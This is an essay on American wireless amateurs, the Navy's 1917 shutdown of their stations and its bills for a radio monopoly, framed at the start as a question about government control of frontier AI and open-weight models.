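# Amateur radio operators and the US Navy's attempt at a wireless monopoly, 1917–1919, and what it suggests about AI

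## Who were the wireless amateurs, and why did the Navy want control of radio?

In April 1917, when the United States entered the First World War, the federal government closed every amateur wireless station in the country. After the armistice the Navy, which had run nearly all American radio during the war, asked Congress to make its control permanent. Amateurs, radio companies and some congressmen opposed the bill. A House committee tabled it in January 1919, and by that autumn amateurs were transmitting again.

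This history can be read as hobbyists beating a state monopoly, which raises a question about AI. If a government took over frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, could the people who build, share and run models outside the large companies resist as the amateurs did? These people include users of open-weight models, whose trained parameters (the numbers that determine how a model behaves) anyone can download, run and modify. The answer depends on how much of the outcome the amateurs caused, and on whether they saved radio as a whole or only amateur radio.

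"Amateur" in this period meant anyone who used wireless without pay, including people who only listened. Many were schoolboys. Thomas H. White, in *Pioneering Amateurs (1900-1917)*, mentions two Boston eighth graders who by 1904 had built a set with a range of eight miles, and a New York club whose unwritten slogan was "Marconi was once an amateur". Some were women, including a landline telegrapher who went on the air in New York in 1911, hoping to become a ship's operator. No American law restricted amateurs' transmitters until late 1912, and in the crowded northeast amateurs sometimes dominated the airwaves.

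### How the sets worked, and why they interfered

Most amateurs sent with a spark transmitter. A battery fed an induction coil, which raised the voltage to many thousands of volts and charged a condenser (now called a capacitor). When the voltage was high enough, a spark jumped across a small air gap. During the brief spark, current surged back and forth through the circuit, about one and a half million times a second on a wavelength of 200 metres, and the antenna radiated part of the energy as radio waves. Each spark produced one burst, which died away like the note of a struck bell. Holding down a telegraph key produced a stream of bursts, short for a Morse dot and longer for a dash.

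The usual receiver was simpler still. It had a long wire aerial, a tuning coil, headphones and a mineral crystal, often galena, with a fine wire resting on it. The crystal passed current more easily in one direction than the other, so it turned each burst of rapid oscillation into a single push on the headphone diaphragm. Hundreds of pushes a second made a buzz that the listener could read as Morse. The set needed no battery, because the incoming wave supplied the power.

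None of this required much money. The only delicate part of a receiver was the detector. An advertiser in The Electrical Experimenter (1915) offered a sealed crystal detector for $3.50 with postage, a little over $100 in today's money. A transmitter needed more equipment: a coil, a condenser and a supply of current. Most early amateurs still built their own from plans in magazines, and from 1905 a New York firm sold a complete beginner's set through national advertisements.

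Spark transmitters caused interference because they sent out bursts of waves that died away quickly. The faster a wave dies away, the wider the range of wavelengths over which its energy spreads. Engineers measured this by the logarithmic decrement, the natural logarithm of the ratio between the height of one swing and the next. Congress eventually set a limit of 0.2, at which each swing keeps about 82 per cent of the height of the one before and the burst takes some 23 swings to fall to a hundredth of its initial height. Crude amateur sets had higher decrements. The receivers of the day could not separate signals finely either, so a boy with a spark coil a mile from a naval station could drown out a ship a hundred miles off without meaning to, even if he thought he was on another wavelength. Alfred Goldsmith, who worked for the American Marconi company, compared amateurs with untuned sparks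 to careless children banging tin pans.

### What the Radio Act of 1912 gave amateurs

Amateurs initially fought regulation, though they later came to terms with it. Late in 1909, Representative Ernest Roberts of Massachusetts proposed a seven-member board to draw up rules for every station in the country. Howeth (1963), in *Achievement of Federal Regulation*, recounts that amateurs sent in numerous resolutions against the plan, and that the manufacturers who sold them equipment backed them because they feared losing a profitable trade. Linwood Howeth, a retired Navy captain writing a history of the Navy's electronics, plainly sympathizes with the Navy, but he records the resistance in some detail. Roberts's proposal passed committee but did not advance further.

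By 1912 some law was coming anyway, since the United States had to carry out an international radio convention that the Senate had ratified. Joshua Alexander, a Missouri Democrat who chaired the House Committee on the Merchant Marine and Fisheries, had introduced a comprehensive radio bill in December 1911. Hugo Gernsback, the amateurs' loudest champion, was an immigrant from Luxembourg who had founded a radio parts business at 18 and published magazines for its customers. In an editorial in his *Modern Electrics*, Gernsback (1912) told readers not to be anxious and proposed limiting amateurs to one kilowatt and to wavelengths up to 200 metres or above 1,000.

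The U.S. Congress's *An Act to regulate radio communication* (1912) never uses the word "amateur". It required every private station that did no commercial business to stay at or below 200 metres and to draw no more than one kilowatt, or half a kilowatt within five nautical miles of a naval or military station. Anyone whose signals crossed a state line, or interfered with messages from outside the state, needed a licence from the Secretary of Commerce and Labor, and so did the person operating the set. Wilful interference could bring a $500 fine or a year in prison. The owner of a non-commercial station could not be penalised for a broad or impure wave until the government had tested the set, notified him in writing and given him the chance to adjust it.

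So the law limited amateurs to wavelengths of 200 metres or less, which were left to them because signals at those wavelengths did not travel far with the equipment of the day. By the early 1920s many people believed that officials had chosen 200 metres to kill the hobby. White finds this melodramatic, since Gernsback himself had asked for that limit, the Commerce Department promoted amateur radio, and selected stations got special licences for longer waves from the start.

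The clause that mattered most in 1917 required every licence to provide that the President, "in time of war or public peril or disaster", could close the station and remove its apparatus, or hand it to any government department, with just compensation to the owner. A licensed amateur had therefore accepted the possibility of closure in advance. But this power came from the licence, and a person who only listened did not need one, so there was room to doubt whether a President could lawfully stop anyone from listening.

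### How many amateurs there were

Estimates of the number of amateurs range from about 6,000 to 400,000, mostly because people were counting different things. The firmest figure comes from the Bureau of Navigation, which issued the licences. Its *Annual Report of the Commissioner of Navigation to the Secretary of Commerce* (1917) lists 6,089 licensed amateur transmitting stations that the Navy ordered closed in April 1917, the source of the round figure of 6,000. A year earlier, the Department of Commerce's *Annual Report of the Secretary of Commerce* (1916) had put the number of licensed amateur operators at about 7,000. The two figures are roughly consistent, since a family or club could share a transmitter and there could therefore be more operators than stations.

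Gernsback's figure of 300,000 was an estimate, and his magazine did not say who made it. J. Keeley's *20,000 American Watchdogs* (1916) reprints the magazine's reasoning. According to the magazine, the government's 1915 list showed only 3,723 amateurs licensed since 1913 because the law exempted receivers and also weak transmitters deep inside large states. These unlicensed stations "have been estimated" at about 300,000. A modern note to The Electrical Experimenter's *A Retrospect* (1915), the article in which Gernsback launched an association for these amateurs, adds that the vast majority of the 300,000 had only receivers.

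There are reasons to doubt Gernsback's number. He had put it at 400,000 in a 1912 letter to a newspaper, so by his own figures the hobby had shrunk by a quarter while licences were rising fast. By 1916 he also had a commercial interest in a high number, as editor of the magazine and president of the Electro Importing Company, which sold the parts. F. A. Collins, writing after the war, estimated that there had been at least 175,000 stations before it, but he gave no count either. It seems safe to say that listeners outnumbered licensed transmitters many times over, though nobody knows by how much. The larger group may have mattered more politically, since a boy with a crystal set had parents who voted, but only the smaller group could pass a message across the country.

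### Three associations and their sponsors

Three national bodies claimed to speak for these people by 1916, and each had its own patron.

The American Radio Relay League (ARRL) began after Hiram Percy Maxim, a Hartford engineer who had invented a gun silencer, could not reach Springfield, 30 miles away, with a one-kilowatt set and asked an amateur about halfway to pass the message on. In April 1914 he and the young Clarence Tuska founded the League to relay messages systematically. It was the least commercial of the three. Maxim and Tuska announced in the first issue of its magazine, QST (1915), that they were publishing it at their own expense, and the League otherwise got most of its money from selling maps, booklets and message blanks. It was also small, with nearly a thousand members in 1916, or perhaps one for every six licensed stations.

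Gernsback's Radio League of America, launched in December 1915, charged no dues. Members pledged to help the government in "war, riot and disaster", and the League kept a list of their stations for official use. The League also gave Gernsback's magazine a following, and many of the magazine's readers bought radio parts. On Washington's Birthday in 1916, League stations relayed a message from coast to coast and delivered it to the President and 37 state governors, a year before the ARRL managed a transcontinental relay.

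The third patron was a radio company, American Marconi. The Wireless Age (1915), a magazine affiliated with the company, announced the National Amateur Wireless Association and promised expert guidance and discounts for clubs. Guglielmo Marconi was the association's nominal president, and its organisers urged clubs to attach themselves to military signal corps. In January 1916 the magazine printed an endorsement from President Wilson's Secretary of the Navy, Josephus Daniels, a North Carolina newspaper publisher. Daniels would soon ask Congress to buy out the commercial stations, including American Marconi's. He evidently saw no conflict between wanting the companies' stations and wanting trained amateurs, and the Navy was already enrolling many licensed operators in a reserve force.

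The amateur associations were hostile to one another. Gernsback's magazine refused ARRL advertisements. In February 1917 the ARRL's magazine, *QST*, warned that all amateurs could lose their licences if they worked with rival relay organisations. The relay manager of Gernsback's Radio League of America replied by calling his critics "struggling nonentities". In April the government closed all amateur stations, whichever association their operators belonged to.

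### The Navy's case

The Navy wanted to run radio long before the war. In September 1906, interference around Boston was so bad that a torpedo boat had to carry messages to President Theodore Roosevelt, who was aboard his yacht off Cape Cod. Roosevelt asked Rear Admiral Robley Evans, commander of the Atlantic Fleet, for a remedy. Evans replied with a memorandum, printed in full in *Renewed Efforts to Establish Control* (Howeth, 1963). He proposed that the Navy control every coast station and carry commercial messages between ship and shore, and that no private inland station have enough power to reach the sea. He reasoned that anyone could put up a station of any power on any wavelength, that such stations would always interfere, and that only the government represented the whole country.

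He had plenty of evidence, and more followed. In 1907 the authorities found they had no legal means to stop an amateur who was maliciously jamming the Washington Navy Yard. In 1909 amateurs blocked the Navy's attempt to contact its fleet on the way home from a world cruise, and ships' captains complained of fake wreck reports. When the naval station at Boston asked amateurs to keep quiet, one replied, "Who ever heard of the navy, anyway? Beat it, you, beat it". Gernsback told readers of the New York Times (1912) that amateurs had done serious damage only once, when a government boat went out in response to a false distress call, and that they had often picked up real calls which other stations would have missed. His point about the real calls is fair, but his claim that amateurs did serious damage only once is hard to square with the record.

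Still, the Navy shared some of the blame. White attributes part of its trouble to its own primitive equipment, and some amateurs handled naval traffic when the Navy's stations broke down. Roberts's file of complaints included cases of government operators interfering with commercial ones. Professional operators were also at fault in Howeth's account. He himself blames constant interference from "chattering operators" for making it hard for the rescue ship *Carpathia* to reach shore by radio after the *Titanic* sank.

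Discipline on the air was a real problem, but licences and penalties could deal with much of it, and after 1912 they did. The case for Navy ownership needed a further argument, which Lieutenant Commander David Todd, head of the Navy's radio division, made in a November 1911 paper that Howeth quotes at length. Companies were putting up competing shore stations within range of one another, and some used the air to relay invoices between cities that already had a cheap telegraph wire. Todd thought the Navy should provide all the shore stations that served ships, because a single chain under one control would give the least interference and the best service. Economists now call this a natural monopoly argument, and it had some merit. In 1906 the Navy's Bureau of Equipment had disagreed with Evans and wanted to leave the companies alone for the time being, but it too expected only one company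 to survive in public radio service. If that was right, the choice was between a public monopoly and a private one. Congress went a little way towards Todd's position in the 1912 Act, which required naval stations to take commercial messages wherever no private station within a hundred nautical miles provided constant service.

The weak point in the Navy's case was its assumption that radio technology would not improve. Interference on this scale came from spark transmitters and poor tuning, and both were improving. In 1909 H. LaVerne Twining, a Los Angeles writer on wireless, had argued that the amateur was only making the need for selective tuning more obvious. The National Electric Signaling Company told Congress that the international rules drafted in 1906 would have blocked improvements that the Army and Navy had since adopted. The company was an interested party, but a single official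 owner might well have had less reason to replace equipment that worked. The duplication argument also had little to do with amateurs, since they ran no shore service and the law had kept most of them on wavelengths that ships did not use since 1912.

The Navy's remaining complaint was about American Marconi, the largest commercial operator, which the British Marconi company controlled. The 1912 Act allowed this, since any company incorporated in an American state could hold a licence, whoever owned its shares. The Navy had disliked Marconi's conduct for years. Evans singled out its stations for refusing to give way to official messages. An American delegate to the 1906 radio conference in Berlin reported that a Marconi-equipped steamer had refused information to a government vessel hunting a derelict. The delegate also reported that a Marconi station had broken in to stop a storm-damaged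 government ship from talking to a merchant steamer, because the government ship carried another maker's set. Britain defended the company's exclusive contracts at the conference. British control of the stations became a more serious concern after August 1914, because Britain was at war, the United States was neutral, and Wilson had made the Navy responsible for keeping American radio neutral.

In January 1917 Daniels publicly urged the government to buy the commercial stations, and Alexander's committee took up a radio bill, H.R. 19350, that the Navy hoped to extend to cover the purchase. Congress had not passed the bill when the United States declared war in April.

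## How were amateur stations shut down in 1917?

The 1912 Act already let President Wilson close amateur stations in wartime, so he needed no new law. The Navy had also silenced amateurs before, while enforcing American neutrality on the air after war broke out in Europe in 1914. *History of Communications-Electronics in the United States Navy* (Howeth, 1963) records that officers in one naval district shut down every amateur transmitter there for a while to teach the owners to send as little as possible.

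On 6 April 1917, the day the United States declared war, Wilson signed *Executive Order No. 2585* (1917), later published by the U.S. Department of State. Under the order, the government would take over the stations needed for naval communications, and all others "may be closed for radio communication". Daniels, as Secretary of the Navy, would enforce the order as he thought necessary. The order did not mention amateurs or receivers.

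The Navy had run 55 stations at the start of the year and used one part of the order to take over 59 commercial ones, according to an officer's post-war report cited by the Naval History and Heritage Command. Daniels used the other part to close every amateur station in the country.

### The letter and the form

Licensed amateurs learned the details from a letter, reprinted in QST's *War!* (1917). It was on the letterhead of the Commerce Department's radio inspectors, but a Navy lieutenant had signed it. He ordered them to close all stations immediately, "both transmitting and receiving". Owners had to lower their aerials to the ground at once, disconnect all apparatus from both aerial and earth, make sure it could neither send nor receive, and leave it that way until the government revoked the order. They then had to confirm on an enclosed form that they had complied. Failure to return the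 form promptly would "lead to a rigid investigation".

The procedure was easy to enforce. A crystal set picks up very little without an aerial or an earth connection, and anyone could see from the street whether an aerial had been taken down. The forms also gave the Navy a list of people who had not answered.

But the letter went to licence holders, and the government did not have the addresses of the many people who only listened. Its wartime power over these listeners was also in doubt, which may be why the lieutenant cited all the President's other authority as well as the 1912 Act. An amateur contesting the order in court would have faced a discouraging precedent. Howeth recounts that in 1914 American Marconi sought an injunction to stop the Navy from interfering with its messages, and the court dismissed the suit for lack of jurisdiction.

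### What the orders banned

Amateurs were forbidden both to send and to listen from the start. Later accounts differ on whether they could still own a set. White, in *Radio During World War One (1914-1919)*, writes that private citizens could not even have an operational transmitter or receiver, and ARRL's *Centennial of Amateur Radio Blackout for World War I* (2017) follows White closely. According to White, a city manager in San Jose, California, announced in April 1917 that possessing a wireless station was treason.

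The wartime documents support White's claim if "operational" is emphasized. On 16 April the Navy Department announced that it would count a station as closed only when the owner had lowered, coiled and sealed the aerial, broken the ground connection, and packed away the dismantled apparatus. It threatened to confiscate the equipment of owners who did not comply, and warned that it would suspect anyone still operating of being an enemy alien. Two weeks later Wilson issued a second order, directing the removal of "all radio apparatus" from stations that the Navy did not need. McGeehan and Wahl, in *To Rule the (Air)Waves*, an essay by a Navy officer and a systems engineer, describe this order as going further than the first, which is true at least of its wording.

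Most owners seem to have kept their equipment, boxed or sealed. In Baltimore, many amateurs got permission to hold back transformers, headphones, keys and buzzers for other uses. Dealers went on selling wireless goods, and the July 1917 issue of QST is full of their advertisements. In the same issue H. J. Burhop, the ARRL's district superintendent for Wisconsin and Minnesota, laid out relay routes for the next season and advertised his entire station for sale. So an amateur could own a dismantled set, and even buy a new one, but could not put it into working order.

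### Sealing the sets

Inspectors disabled spark transmitters by wrapping heavy wire around both poles of the spark gap and joining the ends with red wax bearing the Great Seal of the United States, according to The Electrical Experimenter's *How the Government Seals Radio Apparatus* (1917). Current then ran through the wire instead of sparking across the gap. Anyone who broke the seal risked prison.

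The government had too few inspectors to close stations quickly, and in Baltimore the local club did much of the work. The Baltimore Radio Association offered its help before the order arrived, and some of its officers worried that newspaper stories were giving the public a bad impression of amateurs. The radio inspector asked members to report any station missing from his records, including receive-only ones. Club officers then drove a Navy electrician around the city by day and night, and on Sundays, closing as many as a dozen stations on a good day. In attics and cellars, they found sets that nobody had used for years. Where an owner was away, they took down the aerial and boxed the set themselves. By the time the club described this work in QST, it had met no opposition and had helped close more than 235 stations in a city where the newspapers had reported 80.

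In Buffalo the authorities relied more on the police. M. B. West, the government's radio censor for the district, issued the order on 9 April. He was an amateur and one of the ARRL's relay organisers. New York's governor telegraphed the county sheriff, who sent out sixty deputies with written orders to search for radio apparatus. By 17 April they had dismantled 300 stations in and around the city, and the police had found 21 more. West's staff also set up a receiver in the Federal Building to catch anyone still transmitting. They heard three operators who came on each night, sent a few letters of code and asked how their sparks sounded. These operators were hard to trace because they gave no call signs.

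These two counts give a rough check on the number of amateurs. If the whole country had had as many stations per head as Baltimore, the total would have been about 34,000, and at Buffalo's rate somewhat over 60,000. (Both figures use populations from the 1920 census.) Neither search was complete, and receivers were easy to hide. But amateurs were probably more common in cities than in farm country, and Gernsback's figure of 300,000 is hard to reconcile with these counts.

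McGeehan and Wahl quote a 1915 prediction that dismantling all the private stations would be a "tremendous task" for the government. In Baltimore and Buffalo it took a few weeks, because amateurs cooperated and some did the work themselves. Other cities were slower. During their rounds, the Baltimore parties heard that stations near Philadelphia were still operating and that nobody had sealed any in Washington.

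### Finding the people who disobeyed

Using a transmitter reveals its location, so the Navy set up listening posts around the country. *Guarding the Ether During the War* (Boucheron, 1919) described how they worked. An operator who heard a suspicious signal alerted three stations equipped with radio compasses, receivers that measured the direction a signal came from. Each station took a bearing, and the three lines on a map crossed within about a mile of the transmitter. Investigators then drove there and looked for wires. Some young men had used clothes lines, chicken netting or an insulated iron fence as aerials. The investigators confiscated their equipment, gave them "a good scare", and made sure that the newspapers heard about it.

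Receivers were much harder to find because they sent out no signal for a radio compass to detect. The Navy relied on luck and on observers who travelled the country, many of them former amateurs who knew the tricks. In the Bronx, two young electrical engineers ran fine enamelled wire around the tops of two apartment houses, out of sight under the cornices. An electrician repairing the doorbells accidentally touched the wire and followed it to a third-floor window. Investigators found a long-distance receiver and a careful log of signals from Paris, Rome and the German station at Nauen. The two men proved their citizenship and loyalty. Boucheron thought they might otherwise have been sent to an internment camp.

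Boucheron insisted that offenders were very few compared with all amateurs. He was writing for a magazine that amateurs read, and he could count only those the Navy caught. He was probably right about transmitters, since radio compasses could locate them, but no one knows how many people listened in secret.

The authorities also acted on tips from the public, many of them worthless. James Nassau, a Philadelphia amateur, had packed his set away and was using a buzzer to teach friends Morse code before they enlisted. Neighbours reported him. A special officer came at nine one evening, looked at the buzzer, and admitted he had never seen a wireless set. He returned at half past eleven with a colleague and two Secret Service men. One asked how far the buzzer could send, and another whether it could receive. Nassau told them that if it could, so could every electric doorbell in the city. He described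 the visit in a letter to the September issue of QST (1917), adding that the police had later justified it by saying someone had seen him with a "code book".

Fear of spies motivated much of this, especially the ban on listening. The Electrical Experimenter's *Remarkable Radio Outfit Built By German Spy* (1917) reported that police had seized a small black box from a German citizen named Max Wax, thinking it was a swindler's prop, and had discovered that it could receive messages from Berlin. During the years of neutrality, people all over the country had also reported hidden transmitters working for one side or the other, but Howeth writes that the Navy investigated each report and never found one.

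### Could amateurs have caught spies?

Just before the general closure, Gernsback argued against it in The Electrical Experimenter's *War and the Radio Amateur* (1917). He pointed out that when Britain and France shut down all their private stations, German spies moved their transmitters into touring cars, where they could be found only by chance. He reasoned that closing private stations therefore did not stop spies but did remove the best defence against them, thousands of amateurs listening at all hours. He still promised not to protest if the government decided otherwise.

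His argument has a gap. If only chance could locate a moving transmitter, an amateur with headphones could not locate it either. He could only report hearing something odd, and the Navy would have had to sort through thousands of such reports, presumably about as reliable as the tip about Nassau's buzzer. The amateurs did have one real success. Before the United States entered the war, Charles Apgar of New Jersey spent night after night recording the German-owned station at Sayville, Long Island, on a phonograph, and his recordings helped the government show that the station was sending disguised military messages. But Sayville's location was already known, and finding a hidden station would have taken different skills.

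In September, QST addressed the opposite worry, that amateurs would overhear the Navy. It argued that loyal Americans would do no harm by listening, because anything important was in code and German spies could already hear it. The argument was reasonable, but it did not persuade the Navy, which would have had to work out which amateurs were loyal.

### The question of dummy aerials

In a July editorial, QST's editors suggested that readers spend the war improving their sets with a dummy aerial, or "phantom aerial", a circuit that loads a transmitter as a real aerial would but radiates almost nothing. They knew of a station that had raised its aerial current from 2.75 to 7 amperes over the previous winter through small changes, and they thought three-quarters of amateur transmitters could double theirs. In a comic story in the same issue, a pompous club member is horrified to hear a young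 man describe his latest transmitting tests, unaware that they involve a dummy aerial. *Shut Down and Called Up*, a history by an amateur with the call sign W2PA, interprets the story and the editorial as a way to test reactions to the idea.

If so, the Navy soon ruled it out. On 26 July a Lieutenant Latham wrote that nobody could use radio apparatus for experiments. Clarence Tuska, QST's editor, sent Latham's letter to Washington, and Lieutenant Commander Reed Fawell replied on 16 August on behalf of the Director of Naval Communications. Fawell allowed that a component stopped being "radio" apparatus once its owner had disconnected it entirely from the rest of an installation. Doctors could keep using induction coils for X-rays, and physics laboratories could continue their usual demonstrations. But he forbade any experiment that combined inductance, capacity and enough power to count as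 radiotelegraphy, with or without an aerial. He summarized the rule as "No radio telegraphic experiments at all" and recommended that amateurs learn a second telegraph code instead.

Fawell read the ban broadly. Wilson's April order had closed stations "for radio communication", and a transmitter connected to a dummy aerial does not communicate with anyone. Fawell did not explain his reading, but his reason was probably practical. An owner could swap a dummy aerial for a real one in a few seconds, and an inspector who found a working transmitter would have had to rely on the owner's word about which one he had been using.

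Tuska dropped a planned article on dummy aerials. The September editorial complained that amateurs could now do nothing but "read radio books and think radio thoughts", called the situation undemocratic, and advised readers to obey. On the page facing Fawell's letter, QST printed instructions by Roy Griffith for signalling through the ground with a buzzer and two buried rods at each end. Griffith said the method worked over half a mile. It used no radio waves, so it was arguably legal.

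### Why most complied and many enlisted

Amateurs obeyed partly because they feared the penalties and being suspected. They also had reason to think the closure was temporary. In July, QST told them it had assurance "in black and white" from an unnamed authority that the government would encourage amateurs to reopen after the war. The ARRL's leaders also wanted to help the government. Their resolution, printed with the closure letter in May, put the League's more than 3,000 members at the government's disposal and offered to organise a search for secret stations.

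The Navy badly needed operators. It had started to organise amateurs by naval district in 1916, and early in 1917 it created a class of the Naval Reserve for radio operators. Recruits had to be citizens, pass a physical examination, and send and receive ten words a minute, which a practised amateur could easily do. After the declaration of war the Navy sent the ARRL a 254-word telegram asking for men, and in July QST launched a campaign to find 2,000.

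The Navy paid from $32.60 a month for a beginner to $72 for a chief electrician, plus uniform, food and lodging. Harvard had turned over a building to the Navy, where 150 men at a time were studying circuits and working up to thirty words a minute. For a young man likely to face the draft, this must have looked better than the infantry. The Director of Naval Communications was now Commander David Todd, who had argued in 1911 for Navy ownership of the shore stations that served ships. He wrote to thank Tuska for encouraging readers to enlist. R. H. G. Mathews, manager of the League's central division, reported that nearly every operator on his three main relay lines had either joined up or failed the physical examination. Mrs. Candler of St. Marys, Ohio, had also enlisted and was hoping for a post on the Great Lakes.

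These reports came from people who were recruiting, and not everyone stayed so cheerful. White notes that the amateur Irving Vermilya titled his 1919 QST article about his two years in the Navy "S.O.L.", slang for being out of luck.

Histories often state that nearly 4,000 of an estimated 6,000 amateurs served, and that the Navy's force of radiomen grew from just under 1,000 to nearly 7,000 by the end of the war. The figures for amateurs come from Clinton DeSoto's *200 Meters and Down*, a history of amateur radio that the ARRL published in 1936, 18 years after the war ended. The ARRL had also done much of the recruiting. The 6,000 counts only licensed stations and leaves out unlicensed listeners, some of whom surely enlisted. These figures are therefore not enough to conclude that two-thirds of amateurs served.

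McGeehan and Wahl report that the Navy's own schools supplied over 100 operators a week in 1917 and over 400 a week by 1918. At the higher rate, the schools would have produced 4,000 operators in ten weeks, which is hard to reconcile with a final total of 7,000 unless many graduates went to other duties or the peak was brief. Whatever the exact numbers, the Navy needed the amateurs most in the first months, when it had no time to train beginners, and less by 1918, when its schools were training operators in large numbers.

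### The end of QST

Enlistment and the closure ruined QST, the ARRL's magazine. Subscriptions, renewals and newsstand sales all fell within weeks of the declaration of war. The April issue had 100 pages and the August issue had 44, according to W2PA's history. Tuska expected that he would have to enlist or face the draft, and in June he appealed for someone with "a more or less defective anatomy" to help keep the magazine going. He later took a commission in the Army Signal Corps and set up a radio school at an airfield near Houston.

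In the September 1917 issue, the editors gave no hint that it would be the last for nineteen months. They looked forward to a thousand Navy-trained operators coming home and making amateur radio "a new kind of a game". League members paid their dues by the year, and their memberships lapsed because the League had no magazine in which to ask for renewals.

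## What would the Navy's bills have done to companies and to amateurs?

Joshua Alexander sponsored at least three radio bills, each known as "the Alexander bill". The first became the Radio Act of 1912. His committee heard witnesses on the second, H.R. 19350, in January 1917 and on the third, H.R. 13159, in December 1918. *Attempts to Establish a United States Government Radio Monopoly* (Howeth, 1963) treats the last two as a single bill whose hearings Daniels revived after the armistice. But they were separate bills, because H.R. 19350 lapsed when the 64th Congress ended on 4 March 1917 without passing it. Treating them as one makes the amateurs' behaviour look stranger than it was, because H.R. 13159 threatened amateurs far more than H.R. 19350 did.

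### H.R. 19350 and the companies

A committee from several government departments drafted H.R. 19350, and the Commerce Department invited the radio companies to discuss it on 21 November 1916. Edward Nally, vice-president and general manager of American Marconi, complained that he had had little time to study the draft, then objected to almost every important clause. The draft went to Congress virtually unchanged.

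The bill would have let government stations carry paid messages for the public, while the Secretary of Commerce set the rates that companies could charge. Nally noted that the Secretary could not set the government's rates, so the Navy could undercut the companies until they gave up. His concern was reasonable, because taxes paid for the Navy's stations while a company had to cover its costs from its customers.

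Another clause let the Navy buy any coastal station at a reasonable valuation if the owner wished to sell, though a company losing business to a subsidised rival might soon wish to. Daniels more or less admitted this in a letter of 26 December 1916, which American Marconi's staff magazine, Marconi Service News (1917), quoted at length. He wrote that opening naval stations to paying customers "discourages the extension of any existing commercial systems" and the founding of new ones. John Griggs, American Marconi's president, told the committee that two Navy witnesses, Todd and a Captain Bullard, had admitted that the aim was to coerce his company into selling, according to testimony printed in the March issue of Marconi Service News (1917). In five years, Griggs said, the companies would be glad to sell out.

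The bill would also have made it hard for the companies to grow. The Secretary could refuse a licence to any new station likely to interfere seriously with an existing one, and could decide before construction whether to license its apparatus. Other clauses closed the wavelengths from 200 to 4,000 metres to most commercial use, limited the number of shore stations and stopped existing ones from changing their equipment. Nally accused the drafters of trying to reduce interference by restricting stations instead of doing research to remove its causes. The ban on changing equipment, at least as Howeth describes it, is hard to defend because it would have kept the old spark transmitters in service.

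A company would also have lost its licence if foreigners held a third of its stock or if any of its officers was a foreigner. Guglielmo Marconi was a vice-president of the American company, and Griggs thought the clause was aimed at it. He asked what danger foreign shareholders could pose when the company had to obey American law. That did not answer the Navy's worry that a company under British control might favour Britain in a war. He also warned of a real risk that Britain might retaliate in two or three years, when Western Union needed to renew its permission to land a cable there. According to Howeth, Nally had kept quiet about this clause in November to avoid revealing how much of the stock foreigners owned. During the war the U.S. Shipping Board, which controlled merchant shipping, demanded an affidavit that Americans owned more than half of the stock, and the company could not provide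 one.

### Daniels asks for all the commercial stations

The purchase clause covered only coastal stations, which communicated with ships. In his December letter, Daniels asked the committee to have the Navy buy every coastal and commercial station in the United States and its main territories within two years, after which no such station could hold a licence. He left out the sets aboard merchant ships.

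Daniels argued for a monopoly because stations had to wait for one another to finish, operators quarrelled on the air, and too many of them crowded in when a ship was in distress. Most foreign governments, he wrote, already ran radio as a monopoly or controlled it so tightly that it amounted to one. He also thought that a power to seize stations in wartime would come too late, because the government had to be operating them "before the first hint of possible hostilities".

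Three months later, Daniels made a more theoretical case in *Secretary of the Navy Josephus Daniels to President Woodrow Wilson* (1917), a letter he marked "Do not send". He called radio a "natural Government monopoly". He reasoned that radio energy spreads in all directions, so only a limited number of messages can pass through an area at once, and nobody can own part of the medium the way a farmer owns a field. He concluded that nobody can communicate reliably unless somebody controls all transmission, and that only the government could maintain that control.

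This argument shows that somebody had to decide who could use which wavelength. But the Commerce Department was already licensing stations under the 1912 Act without running them, and Daniels did not explain why the body that assigned wavelengths must also own the transmitters. He also claimed that control must be "absolute", yet his letter would have spared stations that private interests needed for developing radio, training operators, or emergencies where no other fast communication existed. *Secretary of the Navy Josephus Daniels to Congress* (Daniels, 1917), a statement with the same date, made the same exceptions. Neither document mentions amateurs, though many could have claimed to be developing radio or training operators.

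Nally answered the December letter in public and then before the committee on 18 January. Navy witnesses had said the companies were eager to sell their coastal stations. Nally said nobody had authority to say that for American Marconi, and that for the Navy "the wish is father to the thought". He conceded that the coastal stations made no money on their own. The company's main business was renting radio service to ships for a monthly fee, and the stations supported that service much as telephone exchanges support telephones. Griggs explained that the stations also stocked spare parts, repaired sets and supplied replacement operators for several hundred ships, which he said the Navy could not do.

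Nally also asked whether the United States would have led the world in telephones if the Navy had held a monopoly on them from the start. It probably would not have, but one company, American Telephone & Telegraph, dominated the American telephone business, so his example supports private ownership better than it supports competition.

Some leading engineers agreed with him, though several had ties to his company. Arthur Kennelly, a Harvard professor and president of the Institute of Radio Engineers, warned the November meeting in a letter that peacetime regulation could turn into confiscation. David Sarnoff, the Institute's secretary and a rising manager at American Marconi, read the letter aloud. Sarnoff and Goldsmith, who also worked for the company, then made similar protests.

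### H.R. 19350 and the amateurs

Amateurs had much less to lose than companies. They had no commercial stations for the Navy to buy, and the band that the bill closed to companies stopped at 200 metres, where the amateurs' wavelengths began. But the bill's general clauses, which do not seem to have been confined to companies, could have hurt them. Amateurs were always rebuilding their sets, so having to get apparatus approved in advance would have been a nuisance. The Secretary could also have replaced the 1912 Act's fixed decrement limit of 0.2 with his own, and a strict limit could have put many cheap spark sets off the air. Most seriously, the President could have closed stations at his discretion in peacetime, where before he could do so only in an emergency.

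So amateurs had grounds to object, and according to Howeth every amateur association did except the ARRL. He writes that the League, under Maxim, "vigorously supported" the bill, which surprised the others. He cites the February 1917 issue of The Wireless Age for this, and the magazine's ties to American Marconi gave its editors reasons to dislike both the bill and the League.

The League's magazine supports a weaker version of the claim. In February, QST (1917) told readers that Maxim had been working on interference for months and was waiting for a hearing date in Washington. The editors understood that "the new law" might include something to control interference better, and thought that matters could hardly get worse. They did not endorse Navy ownership, or even the bill as a whole, and their March and April editorials do not mention the bill. But if Maxim hoped to get a useful clause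 into the bill, he is unlikely to have asked Congress to reject it. Howeth is probably right that Maxim backed the bill, though the word "vigorously" may come partly from The Wireless Age.

Maxim had a good reason to back it, because interference badly hurt the League's relay stations. The League's report for the New York area counted over 1,000 licensed stations, most of them within fifty miles of the city centre, and said that satisfactory long-distance work was impossible until after midnight. The editors mostly blamed operators of low-powered sets with impure waves, which spread across wavelengths from 200 to 500 metres and could not be tuned out. The law already forbade such signals, but the district inspector might be hundreds of miles away and never hear them, so QST suggested that the government make some of the best station owners deputy inspectors. In March, QST printed a letter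 from A. L. Groves asking for a special class of relay stations that could use 425 metres for about three hours each evening. Stricter rules might have helped the relay operators who ran the League while ruining the hobby for boys with spark coils.

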